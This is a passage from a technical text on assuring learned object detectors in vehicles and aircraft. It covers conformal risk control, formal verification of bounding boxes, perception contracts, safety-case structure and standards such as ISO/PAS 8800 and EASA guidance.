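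The check can stop the car on its own, so its false alarms trigger braking directly. In a simulated drive past a car in the next lane, they caused some extra braking but had little effect on speed. The Waymo test counted only misses, so it does not show how often the check would brake unnecessarily in real traffic. Depth Clustering reduces false alarms with further steps that filter out noise and group points into objects. The proof does not cover those steps, and the filtering could also remove a real obstacle.

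## What can be guaranteed by statistics or by formal proof?

The lidar check comes with a proof because its algorithm is a short geometric calculation. A learned detector has millions of weights, and nobody can work out from them which pedestrians it will miss. Statistical methods can still use held-out images to bound its average error. Formal methods can prove that small changes to an image will not make a correct bounding box wrong, or that a vehicle stays safe as long as the detector's errors stay within stated limits.

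### Limiting the average loss

Conformal risk control adjusts a trained detector's settings, such as its confidence threshold, so that the expected loss on a new image is at most α. The loss measures the detector's errors in an image, from 0 to B. For example, if the loss is the share of people in the image that the detector missed, B is 1. The method needs n labelled images that the network did not train on. These are called calibration images, although the method does not change the confidence scores.

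Let λ stand for how cautious the setting is, so that a higher λ means a lower confidence threshold or a wider margin around each box. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on image i. With 999 images, B = 1 and α = 0.01, the losses may add up to at most 9, because (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.01. In an invented example:

| Confidence threshold | Total loss on 999 images | (Total + 1) / 1,000 | At most 0.01? |
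|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21 | 0.022 | no |
| 0.20 | 12 | 0.013 | no |
| 0.15 | 9 | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.006 | yes |

The engineer would use 0.15, the highest threshold that passes.

The extra B stands in for the new image's loss, which is unknown. Suppose that loss were known, and we chose the least cautious setting that kept the average loss over all 1,000 images at or below 0.01. The new image is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most 0.01. The actual rule uses the worst possible loss for the new image, so it gives a setting at least as cautious, where the loss cannot be higher.

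This argument works for any detector, provided that the held-out and new images are independent and come from the same source. The loss must also never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, and it must reach zero at the most cautious setting. A detector can easily violate the last condition, because for some people it produces no usable box at any threshold.

B / (n + 1) must not exceed α, even if the detector makes no errors on the held-out images. An α of 0.0001, equal to the earlier example's limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000, therefore requires at least 9,999 images. This is a third of the 30,000 encounters that a test without failures needs for 95% confidence.

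The number is smaller because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new held-out images. But a team carries out the procedure once, and its images may happen to be easy. With 999 images, α = 0.01, a loss that is always 0 or 1, and a setting that the team can adjust finely, the true average loss would exceed 1% in about 46% of repetitions and 1.6% in about one in 20.

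A bound on the average loss per image also guarantees less when many images are empty, because images without objects usually count as zero loss. If 90% of the images show an empty road, an average loss of 1% allows the detector to miss an average of 10% of the people in the remaining images.

### Thresholds, box margins and label sets

A detector has several settings that affect each other. If raising the confidence threshold removes the box around a person, for example, no reasonable margin around the other boxes will cover that person. Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC), which Andéol and colleagues introduced, therefore sets the confidence threshold first. It then chooses a margin to add to every remaining box and a rule for giving each box a set of possible labels, such as "car or truck", instead of a single one.

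Both later steps reuse the images that determined the threshold, which would normally invalidate the guarantee. SeqCRC avoids this by computing two thresholds, one with the extra B in the rule and one without it. The detector uses the more cautious threshold on new images. SeqCRC uses the less cautious one, which keeps fewer boxes, only to fit the margins and label sets. These come out slightly larger than necessary, which compensates for using the same images twice.

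The thresholding step can use a simple loss, which is 1 if the detector outputs fewer boxes than there are objects and 0 otherwise. This loss ignores where the boxes are, so three boxes on a parked car would give a loss of 0 for an image with three pedestrians. Position matters only in the next step, which pairs each real object with the nearest box and widens the boxes until they cover enough of the objects. In this pairing, several objects may share one box.

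In the street scene, only the box around the adult in front remained. Widening it by 10 pixels on each side would also cover the adult behind, at least horizontally. Covering the child would take 252 pixels, and the resulting box would contain all three people but also most of the street between them.

Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on 5,000 COCO images, using half to choose the settings and half to check them. They allowed an average loss of 5% for position and 5% for labels, which gives a joint limit of 10%. The measured losses were below these limits or very close to them.

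The cost depends heavily on how the method pairs objects with boxes. The table gives results for DETR, with the growth in side length averaged over width and height:

| Pairing | Boxes per image | Side length, relative to the original box | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mix of both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| By a variant of IoU | 26.4 | 29.1 | 46.8 |

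Pairing by position gives tight boxes but leaves each with more than half of COCO's 80 labels, while pairing by class gives almost one label per box but boxes that can be larger than the image. Mixing the two is a compromise, though a box with nine possible labels is little help in predicting how an object will move. With a joint limit of 20%, the mix needed boxes only 4% longer on each side and averaged 0.9 labels per box, which means some boxes had no label.

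COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so most of the 26 boxes are surplus. SeqCRC limits only losses from missed objects, badly covered objects and missing labels. It cannot easily limit false detections, because precision can go up or down as the threshold falls, which violates the rule's assumption that losses change in only one direction. A detector can therefore meet the guarantee while producing so many false boxes that a car braking for every box would hardly move.

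The choice of position loss also affects how much the boxes must grow. At the 10% limit, covering whole objects required box sides about 58% longer in the best case, while covering most of each object's area required sides only 6% longer. A few missing pixels rarely matter for braking, but Andéol and colleagues note that some critical applications need the whole object inside the box.

They also compared DETR with YOLOv8 at the 20% limit. YOLOv8 needed fewer boxes per image, 15.4 instead of 24.0, but much wider margins. Its boxes had to be made 3.9 times as long on each side to cover whole objects, compared with 1.3 times for DETR. The same guarantee can therefore be far less useful with one detector than with another. An engineer can learn little from a statement that a detector "meets a 20% limit" without also knowing the sizes of the boxes and label sets.

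### Railway signals that got no box

On many secondary railway lines, train drivers have to read signals beside the track, and a detector could help them. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 3,414 frames from videos of 41 French railway lines and marked 3,508 signals. With the confidence threshold fixed at 0.3, they calculated how much wider the boxes had to be to keep the average loss at or below 10%.

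They did this in two ways. One guarantee covered only signals that the detector had already found. The other covered whole images, so a missed signal counted as a loss. The table gives the side length relative to the original box, using margins of a fixed number of pixels:

| Detector | AP at IoU 0.3 | Found signals only | All signals, whole signal covered | All signals, average area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
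| YOLOv5m, original | 23 | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR, original | 29 | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet, original | 45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

YOLOv5m seems best in the third column because it output few boxes, and those were accurate. Once missed signals counted, no margin was large enough for its original version to meet the limit, because when the detector outputs no box in an image, there is nothing to widen and the loss stays at 1. After retraining, it met the limit, but only with boxes about 13 times as long on each side. A box around a signal 20 pixels wide would grow to about 260 pixels wide and could easily contain signals for other tracks.

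A supplier could truthfully report the 1.33 and call it a guarantee of 90% coverage. The reader of a safety case therefore has to check whether the loss includes missed objects.

The number of railway lines also limits the evidence. Andéol and colleagues kept at least 5 seconds between extracted frames to avoid repeated views of the same signal, but frames from one video still share a line, a camera and often the weather. They appear to have divided the data by frame, so the guarantee applies to more frames from similar videos. A guarantee for a new line would have to treat each line, rather than each frame, as one observation. Even if all 41 lines were independent and the detector made no errors on any, the rule could not support a limit below 1/42, or 2.4%.

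### What an average leaves out

The average loss can be low even when the loss on one group of images is high. Suppose 90% of images are taken in daylight, with an average loss of 0.5%, and 10% are taken at night, with an average loss of 5%. The overall average is 0.95%, which satisfies a limit of 1%. For a car that drives only at night, the average loss is five times the limit.

An engineer can apply the rule to each group separately, but each group then needs its own held-out images, at least 99 for a limit of 1% and 9,999 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The engineer also has to identify the group beforehand and have labels for it. If nobody identified wheelchair users as a group, a detector can miss most of them and still meet the limit on average. No method can give such a guarantee for every individual image without further assumptions, as earlier mathematical work that Andéol and colleagues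 cite has shown.

The guarantee also applies only to data like the held-out images. If those contain no snow, the rule gives no limit for snow, however small α is.

### Moving a threshold to new conditions

Patel and Jung tested what happens when a threshold with a statistical guarantee is used elsewhere. Their system combined four separately trained lidar networks and rejected a detection if the networks disagreed too much. They measured disagreement separately for the position and size of the box and for whether there was an object at all. In each frame, they calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong, and the average over frames had to stay below a limit.

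Learn then Test, a method for choosing thresholds, gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control. The engineer lists candidate thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting with the strictest. For each candidate, a statistical test calculates how likely results at least this good would be if the true average loss exceeded the limit. If that probability is at most 5%, the candidate passes and the engineer tries the next. At the first failure, the engineer stops and uses the last candidate that passed. If the data are independent, the limit holds for the chosen threshold with at least 95% confidence.

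Patel and Jung then used each threshold unchanged at another distance, in other weather or on another dataset. In the last case, the detector changed as well. The table describes four moves after which thresholds exceeded a limit, counting every frame as independent. AUROC measures how well the disagreement separates correct detections from wrong ones:

| Move | Share of detections that were wrong | AUROC |
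|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 91.5% → 84.5% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 72.9% → 65.5% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 84.4% → 85.6% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 74.9% → 90.5% |

A threshold chosen for a limit of 10% gave an average of 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, even though the AUROC was slightly higher in rain. Wrong detections were more common in rain, and more of them were in frames with few accepted detections. The networks generally disagreed less on KITTI than on nuScenes, so a threshold chosen on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it did not reveal this shift, and an engineer who monitored only AUROC would have expected the thresholds to work well both in rain and on KITTI.

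At the stricter limit of 1%, only the move from nuScenes to KITTI clearly exceeded the limit in all five random splits of the data. Changes in distance did so in some splits, and changes in weather did so in none. But the thresholds that stayed within 1% after a move accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having an error rate of zero, so a system can meet this limit by ignoring nearly every car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, on missed objects.

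All these results treat frames as independent, which they are not. When Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead, the few comparisons that still gave a definite answer were all ones where a threshold stayed within the lenient 10% limit. The data therefore do not establish whether the thresholds can be safely carried over to rain at a 1% limit. Testing one threshold at that limit would take at least 368 independent rain sequences with no false acceptances, more than 30 times as many as any of their test sets contained.

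### Proving that a box survives small changes

Formal verification uses a calculation that covers every input in a defined set, even when the set is too large to test exhaustively, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a certain amount per pixel.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Suppose pixel value a lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and pixel value b lies between 0.29 and 0.31. A neuron that calculates 2a − b must then output a value between 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73. The software repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has lower and upper bounds for each edge of the detector's box.

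Interval arithmetic gives bounds that are always valid but often too wide, because it ignores dependencies between values. If two neurons always output the same value, and that value can vary over a range 0.02 wide, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.02 to 0.02. This extra width accumulates over many layers. A method called CROWN gets tighter bounds by expressing each neuron's limits as linear functions of the original pixels, but it takes more computation.

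*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extends these methods to intersection over union (IoU). Its method, IBP IoU, finds the lowest IoU with the true box that the bounds on the predicted box's edges allow. IoU falls as any edge moves away from its correct position, so the worst case has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 combinations of the four edges to check.

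For example, suppose the true box runs from 100 to 160 pixels horizontally, the predicted left edge lies between 96 and 104, the predicted right edge lies between 156 and 164, and the top and bottom edges are exact. The worst case is the narrowest box, from 104 to 156, with an IoU of 52/60, or 0.87. A cruder calculation would combine the smallest overlap, 52, with the largest possible box width, 68, and get 52 / (60 + 68 − 52), or 0.68. This bound is needlessly low because no single box can have both that overlap and that width.

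Cohen and colleagues applied this to a small network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They used 40 artificial images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from about 0.6 to 2 kilometres away, and required an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives the share of boxes for which they could prove this, using CROWN for the network:

| Change to the image | Size of change | Cruder IoU bound | Exact IoU bound |
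|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Same brightness added to every pixel | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The exact bound makes a large difference and adds almost no computing time, since nearly all of that time is spent on the network. Plain interval propagation, used in place of CROWN, could not prove any box stable. A proof can fail even when the box is stable, because the bounds on its edges may still be too wide.

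But the changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on a camera's 256-level brightness scale is about 0.004. The largest noise in the table is a fifth of one step, and the largest brightness change is about two steps, far less than a passing cloud would cause.

The proofs were also hardest to obtain when the aircraft was far away and the runway looked small. At a brightness change of 0.002, the proof for one distant image could guarantee only an IoU of at least 0.34. Finding the runway box is only the first step in a landing system. Another team had verified a network that could run after the detector to find the runway's corners. When Cohen and colleagues combined the two sets of results, the noise level at which every tested case was provably stable fell from 0.0002 to 0.00000001, because a chain of networks is only as robust as its weakest part.

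### How close are the proofs to a real YOLO detector?

The runway network outputs one box with no class and no confidence score, so it needs neither a threshold nor NMS. Verification researchers have since moved on to a reduced YOLO network, one of the test problems in their annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it as a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. It takes 52 × 52-pixel images and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, 845 in total.

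A 640 × 640 image has about 150 times as many pixels as a 52 × 52 image. If software shrank the street scene to 52 × 52, the child's box would be less than one pixel wide.

The tools also prove only a modest property, that for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set level. They check the raw output before NMS, so NMS could still delete that box. A proof doesn't limit false detections either.

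Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from the team that proposed the YOLO problem. It solved 3,164 cases across the main track, which covers many kinds of network, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. On a test problem with 32 × 32 pixel photographs, it settled 160 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each, after the organisers of that problem had removed the cases that a simpler method could prove. It settled 38 of 60 cases from networks trained to be easy to verify. Of those 60, 36 had been chosen because they had taken the same tool at least 100 seconds. These networks only name the object in a small picture, which is much simpler than detecting everything in a street.

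The verification tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and another tool had 955. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real processors round every result. Ladner and colleagues found that, near the limit, the same input can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. A safety engineer would therefore need evidence that the verification tool is correct and that the network it checked matches the file in the vehicle.

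Formal verification may well become feasible for larger networks, but better tools alone would not solve the problem of choosing what to prove. Small pixel changes do not include fog, a dirty lens, a person half hidden by a car or a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. Each of these alters thousands of pixels by large amounts, in ways that are hard to describe with a formula. If the allowed change were large enough to include them, it would also include images in which the pedestrian has disappeared, and no detector could meet the requirement.

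Some of the competition's problems use more realistic changes. One covers camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another covers every distorted image of a handwritten digit that a second network can generate within a certain range.

A proof of this kind covers only one labelled image and slightly altered versions of it. If a team proved that the detector finds the pedestrian in every such version of 10,000 photographs, the team would still need statistics to estimate how often the detector misses pedestrians in new photographs.

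### Proving the vehicle safe despite detection errors

A perception contract specifies which errors the detector may make in each situation. Engineers then prove, without analysing the network, that the vehicle stays safe as long as the detector makes only those errors.

For a vehicle that acts in repeated steps, they first choose a set S of safe states, such as positions close enough to the centre line. They then have to show that

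for every true state x in S, and every detector output that the contract allows in x, the next state is also in S.

If the vehicle starts in S, it can then never leave S. Suppose an aircraft taxis along a line and, at each step, corrects half of the sideways offset that its camera system reports. If the true offset is x and the error in the report is e, the next offset is x − (x + e)/2 = (x − e)/2. When x and e are both between −2 and 2 metres, so is the result. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line therefore stays within 2 metres of it, as long as the error never exceeds 2 metres.

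With an object detector, the contract also has to cover misses. Take a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² without delay, with a camera running at 10 frames per second. An invented contract for stationary obstacles within 40 metres could have two clauses:

- The detector reports the obstacle in at least one of any five successive frames.
- The reported distance is never more than 2 metres too long.

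Suppose the car brakes fully, and keeps braking, as soon as it receives a reported distance of 23 metres or less. The report can be 2 metres too long, so the obstacle may be as close as 21 metres before a report would trigger braking. The next report may then take up to half a second to arrive, during which the car travels 6.9 metres. Stopping takes another 13.8 metres. The total is 2 + 6.9 + 13.8 = 22.7 metres, which is less than 23, so the car always stops in time.

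A detector can miss the obstacle in 80% of frames and still meet this contract, as long as the misses are spread out. It can also give the obstacle a wrong label, a loose box or a second box. But a detector that finds 99% of obstacles in every frame and never finds the rest violates the contract. The contract therefore separates harmless errors from dangerous ones for this car, which average precision cannot do. At a higher speed or with slower brakes, the engineers would have to repeat the calculation and might have to set a stricter requirement for the detector.

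A contract is useful only if the detector can meet it and it is strict enough for the proof to work. This contract covers only stationary obstacles. To include pedestrians who walk into the road, the engineers would have to add assumptions about how fast people move and when they become visible.

Someone still has to show that the detector satisfies the contract. For the lidar check, geometry provides much of that evidence. For a learned system, one of the competition's problems covers part of this task. It connects a network that generates runway images to one that steers a taxiing aircraft. The tools have to prove that the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula for every position and heading in a given range. Engineers could use that formula and margin in a proof about the aircraft's path. However, the result applies only to images that the generator can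 produce, and a real camera may record others.

Otherwise the evidence has to be statistical, and the choice of unit matters again. Suppose conformal risk control shows that the distance error exceeds 2 metres in only 1% of frames. If these errors were independent, the chance that a 30-frame encounter contains none would be 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The contract has to hold for the whole encounter, so the team should count each encounter as one unit, with a loss of 1 if the detector breaks the contract at any point.

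A limit of 1 in 10,000 then requires at least 9,999 held-out encounters. At one every 10 hours, as in the earlier example, collecting them would take about 100,000 hours of driving. The result would still be an average over similar roads and weather. A detector that never finds certain people might not meet the limit at any setting.

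## What must a safety case show about a learned detector?

A safety case has to argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, using results that each cover only part of it, such as a statistical bound on the detector's misses or a braking test. It also has to state the argument's assumptions.

### Following one claim down to its evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular system. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also relies on assumptions, which it does not prove.

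Engineers usually start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions.

Take the claim that pedestrians in the braking path are detected in time. No test could confirm it in this form, because it specifies no speed, conditions or permitted failure rate. A testable version for the car in the perception contract example might be: "In daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h, the car detects a pedestrian standing in its path in time to stop, in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters." That contract limits gaps in detection and errors in distance for obstacles within 40 metres. The argument then needs four narrower claims:

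| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector meets the contract, the car stops in time | Stopping-distance calculation, brake tests | The pedestrian is visible from 40 metres and stands still |
| The detector meets the contract in nearly all encounters | Tests on independent encounters | The test encounters resemble those on the road |
| The detector in the car behaves like the one in the tests | Repeated tests on the car's own computer | Nobody changes the network, filters or camera without new tests |
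| The car drives itself only in daylight and dry weather | Tests of the monitor for rain and darkness | The monitor reacts before the detector gets worse |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the whole claim, so the four parts have to share it. If the detector gets half, it may fail in at most 1 in 20,000 encounters, and a test without failures must cover 60,000 encounters instead of 30,000.

The word "standing" excludes a child who runs out from behind a parked car. The safety case would need another claim for that situation, probably about driving slowly past parked cars.

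A safety argument can also fail in ways its developers did not consider. Assurance 2.0, the approach in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), therefore adds explicit counterarguments, called defeaters. One defeater here is that the detector might never find wheelchair users, even if its overall miss rate is low. To answer it, the team would need a separate claim about wheelchair users, with its own tests.

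### What the three road-vehicle standards require

The cause of a missed pedestrian determines which standard applies. If a memory fault corrupts the network's weights, or a programming error in NMS deletes a correct box, the miss falls under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. This standard covers hazards from malfunctions and requires engineers to analyse how severe, likely and controllable each hazard is. If everything works as designed but the detector cannot find people in fog, the miss falls under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which requires engineers to find the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

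ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk. It instead calls for each project to build its own assurance argument. It leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the other two standards.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what developers have to do. Among other things, they must:

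- trace every safety requirement for the AI system to a requirement for the vehicle or to a possible cause of error
- analyse how gaps in the data could violate those requirements
- set pass and fail criteria for every test, and test the AI system both on its own and in the vehicle
- tell the vehicle's engineers about any requirement that the AI system fails, or meets only in some conditions.

The last duty matters most for a detector that works poorly in fog. The vehicle's engineers can add a sensor, reduce the speed or exclude fog from the operational design domain (ODD), but only if they know about the weakness.

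ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the period after launch, including field data, retraining and regular re-evaluation of the argument. It is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue before a full standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and listed it for revision in February 2026.

### The six stages of AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how to build the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method from the University of York called AMLAS, which has six stages:

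1. Scoping: the team describes the component, the vehicle and its environment, and lists the safety requirements that the component has to meet. These do not yet mention machine learning.
2. Requirements: the team translates them into measurable targets for performance and for robustness to changes such as rain. Expert reviews or simulations check that a model that meets the targets would also meet the original requirements.
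3. Data: the team specifies how relevant, accurate, balanced and complete the data must be, then creates separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
4. Learning: the developers record their design decisions and the reasons for them, and use the internal tests to choose among candidate models.
5. Verification: independent testers try the chosen model on data that the developers have not used. Formal proofs can support some claims.
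6. Deployment: the team tests the model on the vehicle's hardware and plans how to monitor whether its assumptions still hold.

Each stage has a GSN template for the team to fill in, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. The sixth stage is easy to underestimate. Paterson and colleagues note that software for small computers may store a model's weights less precisely, which can make the model less accurate. This stage should also catch a YOLO26 model that switches to its other detection head on export.

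AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's engineers have already identified the right safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues also leave three questions open: how to define precise safety metrics for a learned model, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. The first two are problems in the following example.

### A worked example with stop signs

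Hawkins wrote the guide to ISO/PAS 8800 for BSI, the UK's national standards body. The guide applies the specification to a YOLO model that detects road signs for a self-driving vehicle, the same running example used in the AMLAS paper.

The analysis starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. After considering the frame rate, the stopping distance and the decision software, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

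- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in less than 1% of frames. (BSI's wording is ambiguous, and this is the version that Paterson and colleagues give.)
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A detector that never finds 1 stop sign in 20 could meet the first requirement, and every limit on frames has this weakness. The second requirement is lenient because, at 10 frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames adds up to 360 per hour, and the tracking software would have to remove almost all of them.

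Hawkins then combines all three into one target for the model, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Meeting this target doesn't guarantee any of the three. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, with perfect boxes and no false detections, scores 0.90 but falls short of the required 95%.

A high IoU also does not guarantee an accurate position. If the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, a box with sides 5% too long would place a sign at 76 metres instead of 80. That error is more than three times the permitted 1.2 metres, yet the box still has an IoU of 0.91. To justify the mAP target, Hawkins proposes showing that any box with an IoU too low for the target also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs to show the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also has an IoU too low for the target.

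The model must reach the target across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data requirements call for samples of every viable combination and an equal number of samples of each UK road sign. The team has about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign. If all the combinations were viable, even one image of each class in each combination would require 74,304 images.

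The images also come from Germany, although the vehicle will drive in the UK. The team removes signs that the UK doesn't use, but this doesn't add signs that only the UK uses or change the surroundings, which can strongly affect what a detector finds. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones. It uses mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks a random sample of the AI-generated images.

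The developers start from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck. They train many candidates, discard those that fail to meet the targets, and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. People outside the development team then create the verification data, with extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

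Fog is the main concern, and the goal is to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale.

That result supports the goal only if someone converts the haze level into metres of visibility and measures how well human drivers do in the same fog. Paterson and colleagues call their version of the haze plot illustrative and conclude only that the model is robust enough if haze stays below 0.5 in normal operation. Hawkins suggests that the team could use the findings to limit how much fog the vehicle may operate in.

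The example also covers only one iteration of a process that normally takes many, and it assumes that other work deals with hardware faults. It ends with tests of the model, so it doesn't cover installing the model in a vehicle or monitoring it on the road. It is a good guide to the documents a team must produce, but its numbers would not convince a careful reviewer that the vehicle will stop at stop signs.

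### Which evidence supports which claim?

Each kind of evidence from the previous sections supports a different claim:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | The detector misses at most a stated share of people at the threshold in use | The test encounters are independent and resemble those on the road |
| Calibration | About 90% of boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct | The recalibration data match the road conditions and box sizes |
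| OOD monitoring | The system notices inputs unlike its training data | The monitor works on the inputs that cause misses, and the car has a safe response |
| Redundancy | A second channel finds most of the people whom the first misses | The measured rate of joint misses also holds on the road |
| Conformal bound | The average loss on new images stays below a limit | New images come from the same source as the held-out ones |
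| Formal proof | No input in a defined set violates a stated property | The set includes the dangerous changes, and the car runs the network in the proof |
| Field data | Vehicles in service cause harm less often than a stated rate | The company learns of the failures, and the software has stayed the same |

Evidence for one claim cannot make up for missing evidence for another. For example, an excellent calibration result does not support a claim about how often the detector misses pedestrians.

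Test accuracy, calibration, redundancy and conformal bounds all depend on the road resembling the test data. If it doesn't, all four can fail together from this common cause. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can check for this during operation. Hodge and colleagues add that a safety case also needs a plan for responding immediately to an alarm and for correcting the underlying problem. But the monitors for missed objects worked least well on unfamiliar images, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the monitor works.

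Evidence also goes out of date, and a safety case may then describe a detector that is no longer in the car. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 specialists in automotive perception for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They found that written requirements can stop matching what a retrained model does, and that software updates can arrive faster than teams can test them. A new camera causes similar problems if the team doesn't update the requirements and recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data.

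### What Europe's aviation regulator accepts

Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A for the most critical functions to E for those with no effect on safety. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will initially accept models trained on labelled data only at level C or lower. It says there is little operational experience and no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at levels A and B.

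This limit would probably not affect a taxiing aid like Pai's sign detector, whose failures count as minor. It could rule out a learned runway detector that guides a landing without any other check.

EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes assign lower levels to two independent items that back each other up. Two learned detectors in the same component could not get this reduction. This restriction makes sense because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

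The concept paper does not require an independent non-learned channel in every case. If a developer can only partly meet the objectives for training and explainability, one option is to monitor the model's output and switch to a traditional backup when something is wrong. Such protection is more likely to be necessary for more critical functions, and EASA may require it to be independent of the model. A backup cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment. Because of the limit on learned items, conventional parts must do the critical work in functions at levels A and B.

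EASA calls its concept paper a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the concept paper to systems that operate with a remote human or none. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and that AI cannot lower safety expectations.

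For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI both as the main function and as a safety mechanism, so it does not require safety mechanisms to be conventional software.

### Can evidence for a narrow domain be enough?

The case against relying on learned perception alone is strongest where a failure can kill. Direct tests would take millions of hours, formal proofs cover only tiny changes to an image, and no list of open-road situations is complete. Lee and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with generative AI, point out that traditional safety cases rely on exact specifications and well-understood components. Generative AI's behaviour can change with a prompt or a supplier's update. A detector with fixed weights is more predictable, but nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

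The opposite position starts from the fact that safety depends on context, as Paterson and colleagues stress. A hypothetical cart carries parts around a fenced depot at 10 km/h, with the same limit of one severe collision in 10 million hours. It meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, 1 in 10 misses ends in a collision, and only 1 in 100 collisions is severe because the cart is slow. The detector may then miss the pedestrian in 10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻² of encounters, or 1 in 100. Showing this takes 299 independent encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 for the car in the earlier example. The team could stage many of them, because a depot has a limited range of people, equipment and lighting.

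The fence and the low speed provide most of the safety in this example. A safety case may rely on them, but it needs good evidence for both. A sceptic could still doubt whether the team can know its domain well enough. If the depot starts admitting visitors with small children, it no longer matches the assumptions, even if the detector performs exactly as before.

A non-learned channel has a limited domain too. The lidar check can detect a person without recognising that it is a person, but it cannot read a stop sign. A vehicle could compare the sign detector's output with a map, but this would fail at roadworks with a temporary sign. Tasks that depend on recognising what an object is may have no conventional backup, which leaves a choice between better evidence for the detector and a narrower operating domain.

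### Driving models without a separate detector

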